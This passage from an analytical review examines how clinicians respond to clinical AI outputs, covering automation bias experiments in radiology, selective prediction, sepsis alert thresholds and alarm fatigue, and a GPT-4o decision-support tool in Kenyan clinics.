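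A deeper problem is that the method assumes people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are shown, not on which cases the AI decides alone. That is roughly right if people and the AI have separate evidence, but it tends to fail if they share it. In the fact-checking experiment, the correlation between the AI's assessments and unaided people's was only 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones. The correlations that Mastrianni and colleagues found among women with cancer were at least twice as high. A hospital therefore could not safely borrow the cutoffs of 33% and 69%, or even assume that the same method would find the right ones.

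When a physician must read every case, showing the AI's probability raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points (compare the first two rows of the table). Showing only one of three levels (probably false, uncertain or probably true) worked as well as showing the exact probability. A hospital where physicians read every case might therefore gain more from an AI with two thresholds, which separate uncertain cases from confident ones, than from moving the single threshold of an AI that only flags cases.

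## How physicians respond to correct and incorrect AI outputs

Giving a physician the final say makes sense if the physician catches some of the AI's errors and leaves most of its correct answers alone. The best-known threat to this is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other information contradicts it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. Physicians can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct output.

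Physicians who use an AI will make more errors on the cases it gets wrong than they would alone, even if they use it perfectly. In the earlier example of full review, the AI and an ideal physician each have a d′ of 1. The physician finds 88% of ill patients when working alone, but only 58% of the ill patients whom the AI fails to flag, because the absence of a flag is a good reason to require stronger evidence. Similarly, the physician's false positive rate is 58% alone and 79% among healthy people whom the AI flags. Yet per 1,000 patients, the physician with the AI makes 61 fewer false positives than the physician alone and only one more miss. Researchers who study only the cases the AI gets wrong therefore can't distinguish automation bias from sensible use.

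### Agreement in routine practice

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* covers 389 radiologists at a large academic health system, who read 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs) between 2012 and 2024. The hospitals introduced the AI in stages from August 2019. When it detects a clot, the scan moves to the top of the queue and an orange alert appears, with a heat map over the suspicious region. The table shows how often radiologists and the AI agreed, per 10,000 scans.

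| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the scan | 890 | 170 |
| AI did not flag it | 160 | 8,780 |

The average radiologist agreed with 84% of the AI's flags and 97% of its negative results. The two kinds of disagreement were almost equal in number, and the percentages differ mainly because the AI cleared more than eight times as many scans as it flagged. The paper instead interprets the difference as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily.

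The study had no independent record of who had a clot, so these figures don't measure accuracy. The 170 rejected flags could be false alarms or clots that the radiologists missed, and when the radiologist and the AI made the same mistake, it counted as agreement. The figures also don't show how much the AI influenced the radiologists, many of whom may have reached the same answer on their own. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was open, and the radiologist hovered over the AI's key image for only about a third of alerts.

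Radiologists rejected 30% of flags in the first year but only 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. At the overall flag rate, they accepted about 190 more flags per 10,000 scans. They may have learned from patients' outcomes that the AI was usually right, in which case most of those additional flags were probably clots they would otherwise have missed. But if they had stopped checking, more of the flags were false alarms, and healthy people took blood thinners unnecessarily. Hospitals may also encourage agreement with the AI to limit their liability, according to the paper. Rejections would fall in each case, so telling these explanations apart would require an independent diagnosis for each scan, to show whether the newly accepted flags were right.

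Repeat scans provide a little evidence about whether radiologists were right to reject the AI's flags. When patients were scanned again within 30 days of a rejection, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot in 31% of them, and neither found one in 65%. But these percentages appear to come from only 26 patients, and a clot can form or dissolve within a month.

Radiologists also differed widely in how often they rejected the AI's flags. Those at the 95th percentile rejected about 65% at first, 30% by the second year and 50% by the fifth. The paper suggests that radiologists may have deferred too much to the AI for a while and then become more independent. Chance could also explain much of this pattern. The median radiologist read about five of these scans a month, which would produce about seven flags a year, so three or four cases are enough to take a radiologist from rejecting none to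 rejecting half.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can learn more by choosing the AI's errors themselves, as two 2023 experiments did with simulated AI. In the first, *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. The supposed AI suggested a grade for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

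The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Sánchez considers this good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not an estimate of how often it would mislead them in practice. The AI's error rate of 30% was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The results also don't separate suggestions that were too alarming from those that were too reassuring.

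In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of them showing lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they received made-up AI results that missed four cancers and flagged eight healthy people. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's record, and whether a box marked the suspicious area.

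| Session | Radiologists' misses on the four cancers the AI missed | Radiologists' false positives on the eight healthy people it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Both kinds of AI error made the radiologists less accurate. The false positives were on X-rays that the radiologists already found hard, since they wanted a CT for about half of them without AI. The cancers were easy to see, but the AI's "Normal" label still led radiologists to miss between a fifth and a third of them.

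The evidence for the effects of the interface is much weaker. The analysis covers only five radiologists, because a sixth detected the deception. That leaves 20 readings of cancers the AI missed and 40 readings of false positives in each session. The benefit of the box for missed cancers (p = 0.04) therefore amounts to two or three readings, and the benefit of deleting the AI's result for false positives (p = 0.03) amounts to about two. The session with boxes always came last, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

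Later experiments have tested commercial systems and language models, and have examined which physicians are most at risk. Training may not be enough to protect them. Sánchez describes a 2026 trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. Half of them received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the problem without removing it.

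### False positives and experience

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial AI for detecting brain aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. The researchers chose ten scans on which the AI had wrongly marked at least one spot. They showed the radiologists five correct examples beforehand to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

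The three least experienced readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology. Without the AI, they rated an aneurysm "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 ratings of the spots the AI wrongly marked. With the AI, they did so in only seven, and they recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times instead of nine. Three board-certified radiologists gave that rating 18 times without the AI and 14 times with it, a difference that could be chance. Three neuroradiologists gave it 19 times in both cases. No group recommended more catheter angiograms, the invasive test for aneurysms, when using the AI.

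The residents also had the most to gain from the AI. Across all scans, their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% and their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though the drop in specificity could be due to chance (p = 0.20). If both changes held in a population in which 2% of people have an aneurysm, the residents would find 62 more aneurysms per 10,000 people and produce 1,470 more false positives, or about 24 for each extra aneurysm. The real number of extra false positives would probably be lower, since half of the scans in the study were selected because the AI had made mistakes on them.

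Physicians may also act on a flag without believing it. Two of the nine readers said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Similarly, Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists went along with more false flags when they thought the AI's result would stay on record. In such cases, better training in reading images would not remove the extra tests.

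### Cases the AI misses

Many readers in the aneurysm study assumed that a commercial AI had high sensitivity, and they worried little about what it might miss. An eye-tracking study published in July 2026 shows why that could be dangerous. Ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts, including 14 cases with AI false negatives and 14 with false positives (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers also fixated less often and for less time when reviewing those cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

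The fall of 32 percentage points is close to the 30 points that an ideal physician loses in the example above, so its size alone doesn't prove that readers trusted the AI too much. The eye movements are more worrying because they suggest that readers looked less carefully at unflagged images, whereas the ideal physician looks just as carefully and then requires stronger evidence. Looking less carefully would also make readers less likely to notice anything else on the image.

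Radiologists could still find more cancers overall despite a loss of this size. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 85 of 100 cancers, including seven of the ten that the AI misses. If the radiologist finds only four of those ten because the AI didn't flag them, they have to find 81 of the 90 flagged cancers to break even, compared with 78 without the AI. Flags that draw attention to the right place could easily help the radiologist find those three additional cancers.

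Another eye-tracking study found signs of this benefit. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 breast radiologists read screening mammograms with and without a commercial AI. Hall (2025) reports that with the AI they spent longer looking at the lesions, and their area under the ROC curve was 4% higher, with no difference in sensitivity or specificity. These results are averages over all 150 cases, so they can't be used to tell how the radiologists did when the AI was wrong.

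*Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on AI prompts and eye movements in mammography, concludes that thresholds should account for the harm done by false negatives, which presumably means lower thresholds. The AI would then flag more cancers, but physicians might examine unflagged images even less carefully because those images would be more likely to be healthy. The total number of missed cancers could still fall, but by less than predicted by a calculation that assumes physicians' reading doesn't change.

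### When physicians overturn the AI

Radiologists were more sceptical of an AI than of other radiologists in an experiment reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026). Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The second readers could see the first reader's marks and could accept, dismiss or add to them. At random, the first reader was either a commercial AI or one of five other radiologists, and the second reader either knew which it was or did not. The table pools all first readers and counts each breast separately.

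| First reader's answer | Readings | Second reader changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Correctly cleared the breast | 998 | 55 (6%) |

Second readers corrected about half of the false alarms and fewer than two fifths of the misses. They also introduced new errors. On net, they reduced false alarms by 138 but found only seven more cancers, because they dismissed 13 that the first reader had marked.

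Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had marked, and in all 13 cases the first reader was the AI, not another radiologist. They were also better at correcting the AI's errors. When the first reader was equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. So the radiologists distrusted the AI more, which helped when it raised a false alarm and hurt when it had found a cancer.

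When the AI read first, the second reading raised sensitivity from 83.6% to 85.2% and specificity from 71.5% to 79.5%. When a human read first, sensitivity rose from 84.3% to 90.7% and specificity hardly changed (84.5% before the second reading and 83.6% after). The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the human first readers' sensitivity, which left it with much lower specificity. Second readers corrected some of its many false alarms, but the final specificity was still lower than with a human first reader.

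Some of the AI's errors may have been easier to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large benign calcifications, but only 21% of those about benign masses. The radiologists had also received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, which may explain why they were more sceptical than the physicians in an earlier experiment that Sánchez reviews. Wrong advice misled those physicians about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert.

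Knowing that the first reader was the AI also helped second readers, who corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't. They dismissed about as many real cancers either way (seven when they knew, six when they didn't). A hospital could therefore try telling physicians where an opinion came from and how often that source tends to be wrong, which takes little effort. The size of the benefit in ordinary screening is uncertain, because cancers are far rarer there than in the study and radiologists usually have earlier mammograms for comparison. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

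A larger study of British screening, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, found that arbitration also removed mistaken AI recalls but overruled some correct ones.

### When the AI withholds its answer

If wrong outputs mislead physicians, a system could withhold those that are likely to be wrong. Computer scientists call this selective prediction. Simulations of it usually assume that when an output is withheld, physicians decide as they would without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, most of them hospital physicians, in nine US states.

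The clinicians treated hypothetical patients, based on 45 real ones, who were short of breath because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination of these. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, the AI gave a separate score for each disease. One group saw every score. For the other group, the researchers replaced all the wrong scores, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the decisions for which the score was eligible to be withheld.

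| | Correct treatment decisions | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI's wrong scores shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI's wrong scores withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the extra false positives but none of the extra misses. Clinicians failed to treat a disease the patient had about as often when the AI withheld its score as when it gave a wrong one. In severe infections, for example, the resulting delay in antibiotics could do more harm than an unnecessary course.

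Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found no sign of the disease. That would be reasonable with an ordinary alert system, where no alert means a low score. Here it was mistaken, and the clinicians had confirmed before starting that a deferral might hide either answer. The scores that remained on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. If the AI rated heart failure as likely and deferred on pneumonia, a clinician might attribute the breathlessness to heart failure, treat that and not give antibiotics.

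The order of the cases may also explain the rise in misses. The three patients without AI always came first, so clinicians may have missed more later because they were tired or hurried. This would fit the rise of about ten percentage points in both groups. It doesn't explain as easily why false positives rose only when clinicians saw the wrong scores. A group that treated all nine patients without AI would have shown whether misses increase in later cases even without it.

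Misses rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work and by two points among those who had. Clinicians may learn from experience what a deferral means. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, whereas a hospital's system would have to estimate which scores were wrong.

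The result matters for any workflow with two thresholds. The simulations of decision referral in breast screening assumed that radiologists would read the uncertain cases as they had before. Those simulations overestimate sensitivity if physicians treat a referral as mild reassurance, and may underestimate it if physicians treat a referral as a warning. The message that comes with a referred case therefore needs testing along with the thresholds.

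### Which errors are easiest to reject

Most of these experiments used an AI with a fixed balance between misses and false alarms. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) varied that balance while keeping the AI's accuracy at 75%. The participants were 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online game in which people judge whether blood is flowing or has stalled in videos of mouse brain vessels. They judged 40 videos alone, practised with a simulated AI, and then judged 40 more with its suggestions. Half of the videos showed stalls. In the table, a stall is a positive result, and each pair of figures gives sensitivity, then specificity.

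| AI's setting | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI | Wrong suggestions that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75%, 75% | 57%, 75% | 66%, 79% | 56% |
| High specificity | 55%, 95% | 56%, 75% | 60%, 84% | 48% |
| High sensitivity | 95%, 55% | 59%, 77% | 72%, 81% | 68% |

The volunteers were better at recognising flowing blood than at spotting stalls. They were likely to miss the stalls that the specific AI missed, but when the sensitive AI wrongly suggested a stall, they could often see that the blood was flowing and reject the suggestion. They did this even though only five of the 16 people who answered a question about the sensitive AI's errors knew that it made more mistakes on flowing vessels.

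All three settings improved accuracy, and the differences between them were not statistically significant for the volunteers as a whole. Among the 33 volunteers of middling skill, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% at the high-sensitivity setting and by four percentage points at each of the others. Only eight of them used the high-sensitivity setting, so the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The setting made no clear difference to the weakest or strongest volunteers, although there were few of either.

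In at least some tasks, physicians do better on the AI's false positives than on its misses. The retina specialists in Baek and colleagues' study, who could not see the AI's answers, were right on most of its false positives but few of its misses. Residents in the aneurysm study, however, accepted many false flags that neuroradiologists rejected. A sensitive setting therefore suits reviewers who can tell a false flag from a real one, and a hospital can check this by measuring its own physicians' specificity on cases the AI wrongly flags.

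Disease prevalence also limits how far the mouse experiment applies to screening. Half of the videos showed stalls, and the sensitive AI produced about one false flag for every two correct ones. At 1% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 47 false flags for every correct one.

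## Alarm fatigue and the case for higher specificity

A physician who gets 47 false flags for every correct one may stop looking at them carefully, which is the usual argument for setting clinical AI to high specificity. When a disease is rare, most alerts are false. As false alerts accumulate, clinicians respond to fewer alerts, including true ones. A less sensitive AI that raises fewer false alarms could therefore help them find more disease.

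*Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on PSNet, a US government website about patient safety, gives the standard version of this argument. Its examples include 66 intensive care beds whose monitors produced more than two million alerts in a month, and a teenager who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to ignore the alerts.

### Effective sensitivity

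An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, so effective sensitivity is the AI's sensitivity multiplied by the share of its true alerts that clinicians act on. Suppose an AI monitors 1,000 hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs prompt treatment, and 2% of them have it. The hospital can choose between two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
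| Sensitivity, specificity | 90%, 80% | 75%, 95% |
| True alerts | 18 | 15 |
| False alerts | 196 | 49 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 23% |
| Assumed response to true alerts | 60% | 90% |
| Cases acted on | 10.8 | 13.5 |
| Effective sensitivity | 54% | 67.5% |

Setting A detects three more cases than B, but clinicians act on about three fewer.

The response rates in this example are invented, and the result depends on them. Clinicians act on more cases with A only if their response rate to its true alerts is more than 75/90, or 83%, of their rate for B's. If they act on 90% of B's true alerts, they would have to act on more than 75% of A's. The case for B therefore holds only if A's extra false alerts reduce the response rate to true alerts by more than a sixth.

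If clinicians treat more ill patients at setting B than at setting A, B is better however the hospital weighs misses against false alerts, because it also produces fewer false alerts. If clinicians respond equally well at both settings, the choice depends on that weighting. A then finds at most three more cases than B and produces 147 more false alerts, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 49 times as bad as a false alert. A hospital that puts the ratio lower should choose B even if its staff have no alert fatigue.

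Effective sensitivity also leaves out the patients whom clinicians would find without the AI. If clinicians find half of the cases that no alert led them to, the totals become 15.4 for A and 16.8 for B, which halves B's lead.

### False alerts for sepsis

Evidence on sepsis supports the claim that most alerts are false. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A 2021 independent validation covering 38,455 hospitalizations found 33% sensitivity, 83% specificity and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributes the difference from Epic's own results to Epic's definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes. *External validation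 of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a 2024 study of two county emergency departments, also concluded that the model's sensitivity was too low to be useful.

Changing the threshold could not have fixed that model. It already missed two thirds of cases, and a higher threshold would have made it miss even more. A lower threshold would have produced more false alerts, which already outnumbered true ones by seven to one.

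The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, raises fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, though more than 100 health care organizations still had the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, 3.3% of which involved sepsis (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). At each system they chose the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity. Between 13% and 26% of the encounters that version 2 flagged involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. The score needed for 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, which is a good reason for hospitals to test their own alerts.

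These percentages count each patient's stay once, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues also checked every score above the threshold and found that sepsis began within four hours after only 2% to 4% of them.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap in 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. When they counted by hospitalization, version 2 of Epic's sepsis model had 62% sensitivity and 87.6% specificity at Epic's suggested threshold, with six false alerts for each true one. When they counted by prediction and looked eight hours ahead, there were 24 false alerts for each true one, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

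Counting by hospitalization overstates a model's accuracy, partly because patients without sepsis usually leave sooner and so have less time to trigger a false alert. Counting by prediction can understate it, because an alert nine hours before sepsis begins counts as false even though it identified the right patient. Many hospitals also mute further alerts about a patient for some time after the first, so staff don't necessarily see every high score.

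Wong and colleagues recommend such muting, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger false alerts early on, and muting then hides the alerts closer to onset. Muting might harm patients less than that figure suggests, since a clinician who took the first alert seriously might not need the second.

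Some hospitals have paused or replaced sepsis alerts that fired too often. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported receiving too many. At another hospital, an early sepsis tool produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. According to *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, the team that developed its replacement chose a threshold intended to avoid alert fatigue and accepted 76% sensitivity instead of the planned 80%. These cases show that clinicians can stop responding to a tool that produces too many false alerts, but not how many more true alerts they would answer if it produced fewer false ones.

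The benefit of answering a true sepsis alert is also uncertain. In a five-hospital study of TREWS, a different sepsis alert, mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, rates this study at serious risk of bias because clinicians may respond faster to patients who are more obviously ill or on shifts with more staff. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes an emergency department where sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after nurses began receiving AI alerts. Neither study randomized patients or clinicians, so other changes in care could explain part of the benefit.

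### What override rates measure

The usual evidence that clinicians ignore alerts is the override rate, the share of alerts that they dismiss or go against. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined studies of the warnings physicians see when they prescribe two drugs that may interact. Physicians overrode 79.8% of these warnings (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

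Many of those overrides were probably right. Two drugs may interact only at high doses, or the patient may have taken both for years without trouble. The physician may know about the risk and plan to watch for it. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons physicians gave for overriding, though some may have picked it just to close the window. According to PSNet, most medication alerts are so inconsequential that clinicians should ignore them.

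In the sepsis example, clinicians who acted on every true alert and dismissed every false one would override 92% of alerts at setting A and 77% at setting B. Switching from A to B would therefore lower the override rate even though the clinicians' judgement had not improved.

Effective sensitivity can be high even when clinicians override most alerts. Suppose clinicians at setting A act on 80% of true alerts and 10% of false ones. They override 84% of all alerts, which looks like severe alarm fatigue, but their effective sensitivity is 72%, higher than the 67.5% for setting B in the original example. Clinicians override large numbers of true alerts only if they can't tell them from false ones or have stopped trying.

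O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the proportion of alert overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. Some of that spread must come from differences in the alert systems and in the standards reviewers applied. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

Clinicians can also have good reason to treat after a smaller share of alerts when the AI raises more false alarms. An alert raises the chance of sepsis from 2% to 8% at setting A and to 23% at setting B. A clinician who would start antibiotics at a 10% risk should treat after an alert at setting B unless there is a reason not to, but should look for further signs of infection after an alert at setting A. If that is why a smaller share of alerts leads to treatment at setting A, urging staff to act on them as they would at setting B would cause overtreatment.

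Researchers seldom distinguish overrides based on clinical judgement from those caused by fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for clinicians. Only one had a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

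Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences such as a busy season. This is clearly a better measure than override rates, although they acknowledge that nobody has validated it. It would also miss a hospital whose staff distrusted an alert from the start, because their responses would not have fallen from a higher baseline.

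The best way to reduce inappropriate overrides depends on why physicians override alerts. In one study of outpatient care, inappropriate overrides were most common for drug interaction alerts, although physicians overrode other types of alert more often. General fatigue should affect all types about equally, so the physicians may have underestimated the danger of interactions. Clearer warnings about severity might help them more than higher specificity, which could hide dangerous interactions.

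### Four causes of alarm fatigue

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. Some no longer noticed the less conspicuous alerts. Others recognized a pop-up by its title or colour and closed it without reading the rest, which one doctor compared to whack-a-mole. Others found alerts tiring because they did read and think about them. The researchers conclude that alert fatigue is a matter of degree and has several interacting causes. Four of these causes bear on the choice of threshold.

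One cause of alarm fatigue is low predictive value. Doctors stop considering an alert once they learn that it is seldom relevant. A higher threshold addresses this directly.

The number of alerts is a separate problem, since even correct alerts take time. But one AI may contribute little to the total. PSNet cites a study in which primary care clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs received more than 100 alerts a day. A doctor responsible for 20 of the patients in the sepsis example would get about four alerts at setting A and one at B. If the same doctor also received 100 other alerts, they would hardly notice the difference between the two settings.

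Doctors can pay less attention to an alert when it repeats, even if it was useful the first time. One doctor in the interviews described reading an alert once and then dismissing it on later days without remembering which drugs it concerned. A higher threshold helps only indirectly, because a patient whose score stays high will keep triggering the alert. The hospital has to decide when an alert may reappear, and the muting results show that this is difficult.

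Whether an alert interrupts the doctor depends mainly on its design. A pop-up stops the doctor's work whether or not it is correct, while the doctor can check an icon later. However, the doctors mostly failed to notice the less intrusive alerts, so doctors may not respond to alerts that don't interrupt them.

The interviews can't show how much each cause contributes, and most of the alerts were warnings and reminders about prescribing and routine care, not AI predictions. Still, the interviews suggest that a hospital should find out why staff ignore an alert before it lowers sensitivity to make the alert less frequent.

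Studies have reached different conclusions about how the number of alerts affects clinicians' response. PSNet concludes that fatigue grows with exposure to alerts, whereas Ray and colleagues cite research that found an inconsistent, non-linear relationship between the number of alerts and acceptance. The radiologists described earlier, who checked scans for lung clots, accepted more of the AI's flags over time. None of these findings shows how the response to true alerts at one threshold compares with the response at another, which is the ratio required for the sepsis example.

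### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

Psychologists have compared thresholds more directly, though not in medicine. They distinguish compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance. An operator who doesn't trust a silent alarm has to keep checking the raw data, which leaves less attention for other work.

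In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots keep a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course, with help from an automated alert. The alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft for one group of 12 pilots, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms for another group of 12.

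The group with more false alarms did better. Their d′ for detecting conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the other group. This is comparable to having sensitivity and specificity of 95% each instead of 83% each. Their tracking errors were also 11% smaller. In some conditions they took about a second longer to respond, a mild sign of the "cry wolf" effect.

Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain so large a gain in detection. Slower responses may have contributed by giving conflicts more time to become obvious, and the alert in the second experiment was also slightly more accurate. More importantly, about 70% of the alerts were correct in the condition with more false alarms. The researchers advise caution about applying the result where fewer than half are correct, and in the sepsis studies at most 26% were. The experiment is good evidence against a general rule that false alarms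 do more damage than misses, but it doesn't refute the argument for specificity in a hospital where disease is rare.

Misses affect behaviour in hospitals too. Setting B gives no alert for five of the 20 patients with sepsis, compared with two at setting A. Staff who take the lack of an alert as reassurance, a form of automation bias, may examine those patients less carefully.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

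Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested alerts in ordinary practice. Its tool, AI Consult, uses the language model GPT-4o to review the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. The tool checks for mistakes in care rather than for a particular disease, so a false alert is one that flags a sound decision. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may open. When a red pop-up appears, the clinician must read and acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

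*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The table shows how often the reviewers found an error in a part of the visit, grouped by the AI's final colour for that part. It includes visits in which the AI ran without showing the clinician its colours.

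| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours gave information about errors in the history, diagnosis and treatment but none about errors in the tests. Even for diagnosis, reviewers found an error in fewer than half of the visits whose final colour was red. Pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately better than chance on whether a visit contained an error, so the true differences in error rates between colours may be larger.

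During development, early versions of Penda's tool gave too many red alerts for details missing from the patient's history. The details really were missing, but recording them all would have required too great a change in how the clinics worked, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. Korom and colleagues report that when a threshold is too low, the excess of alerts is obvious at once and clinicians may start to ignore them. They don't give response rates for the different thresholds. The episode shows that a correct alert can still be useless to the person who receives it, which predictive value doesn't capture.

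A software fault made the problem worse during testing. When a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the AI reviewed the section they were still writing, which could trigger another. Penda fixed this without reducing sensitivity by changing when the AI ran.

Clinicians responded poorly at first. In 35–40% of visits, the AI's last assessment of some part of the visit was still red, about the same as when the AI ran silently. Penda then made the software faster, refined the alerts, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how their own rate of red visits compared with their peers'. The share of visits left in red fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% among clinicians without the tool. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be chance, and 12.7% afterwards. Because Penda's changes overlapped, their separate effects are unknown, but coaching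 and faster software are worth trying before a hospital gives up sensitivity. The median consultation was longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore reduce treatment failure modestly, but a large reduction is unlikely.

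Experts also reviewed the AI's advice in 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of it mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Yet clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Bad advice can't explain most of this, so making the red alerts more selective would probably not have solved the problem. (Appropriate advice may still concern something minor, and the trial offered clinicians no extra incentives to follow it.)

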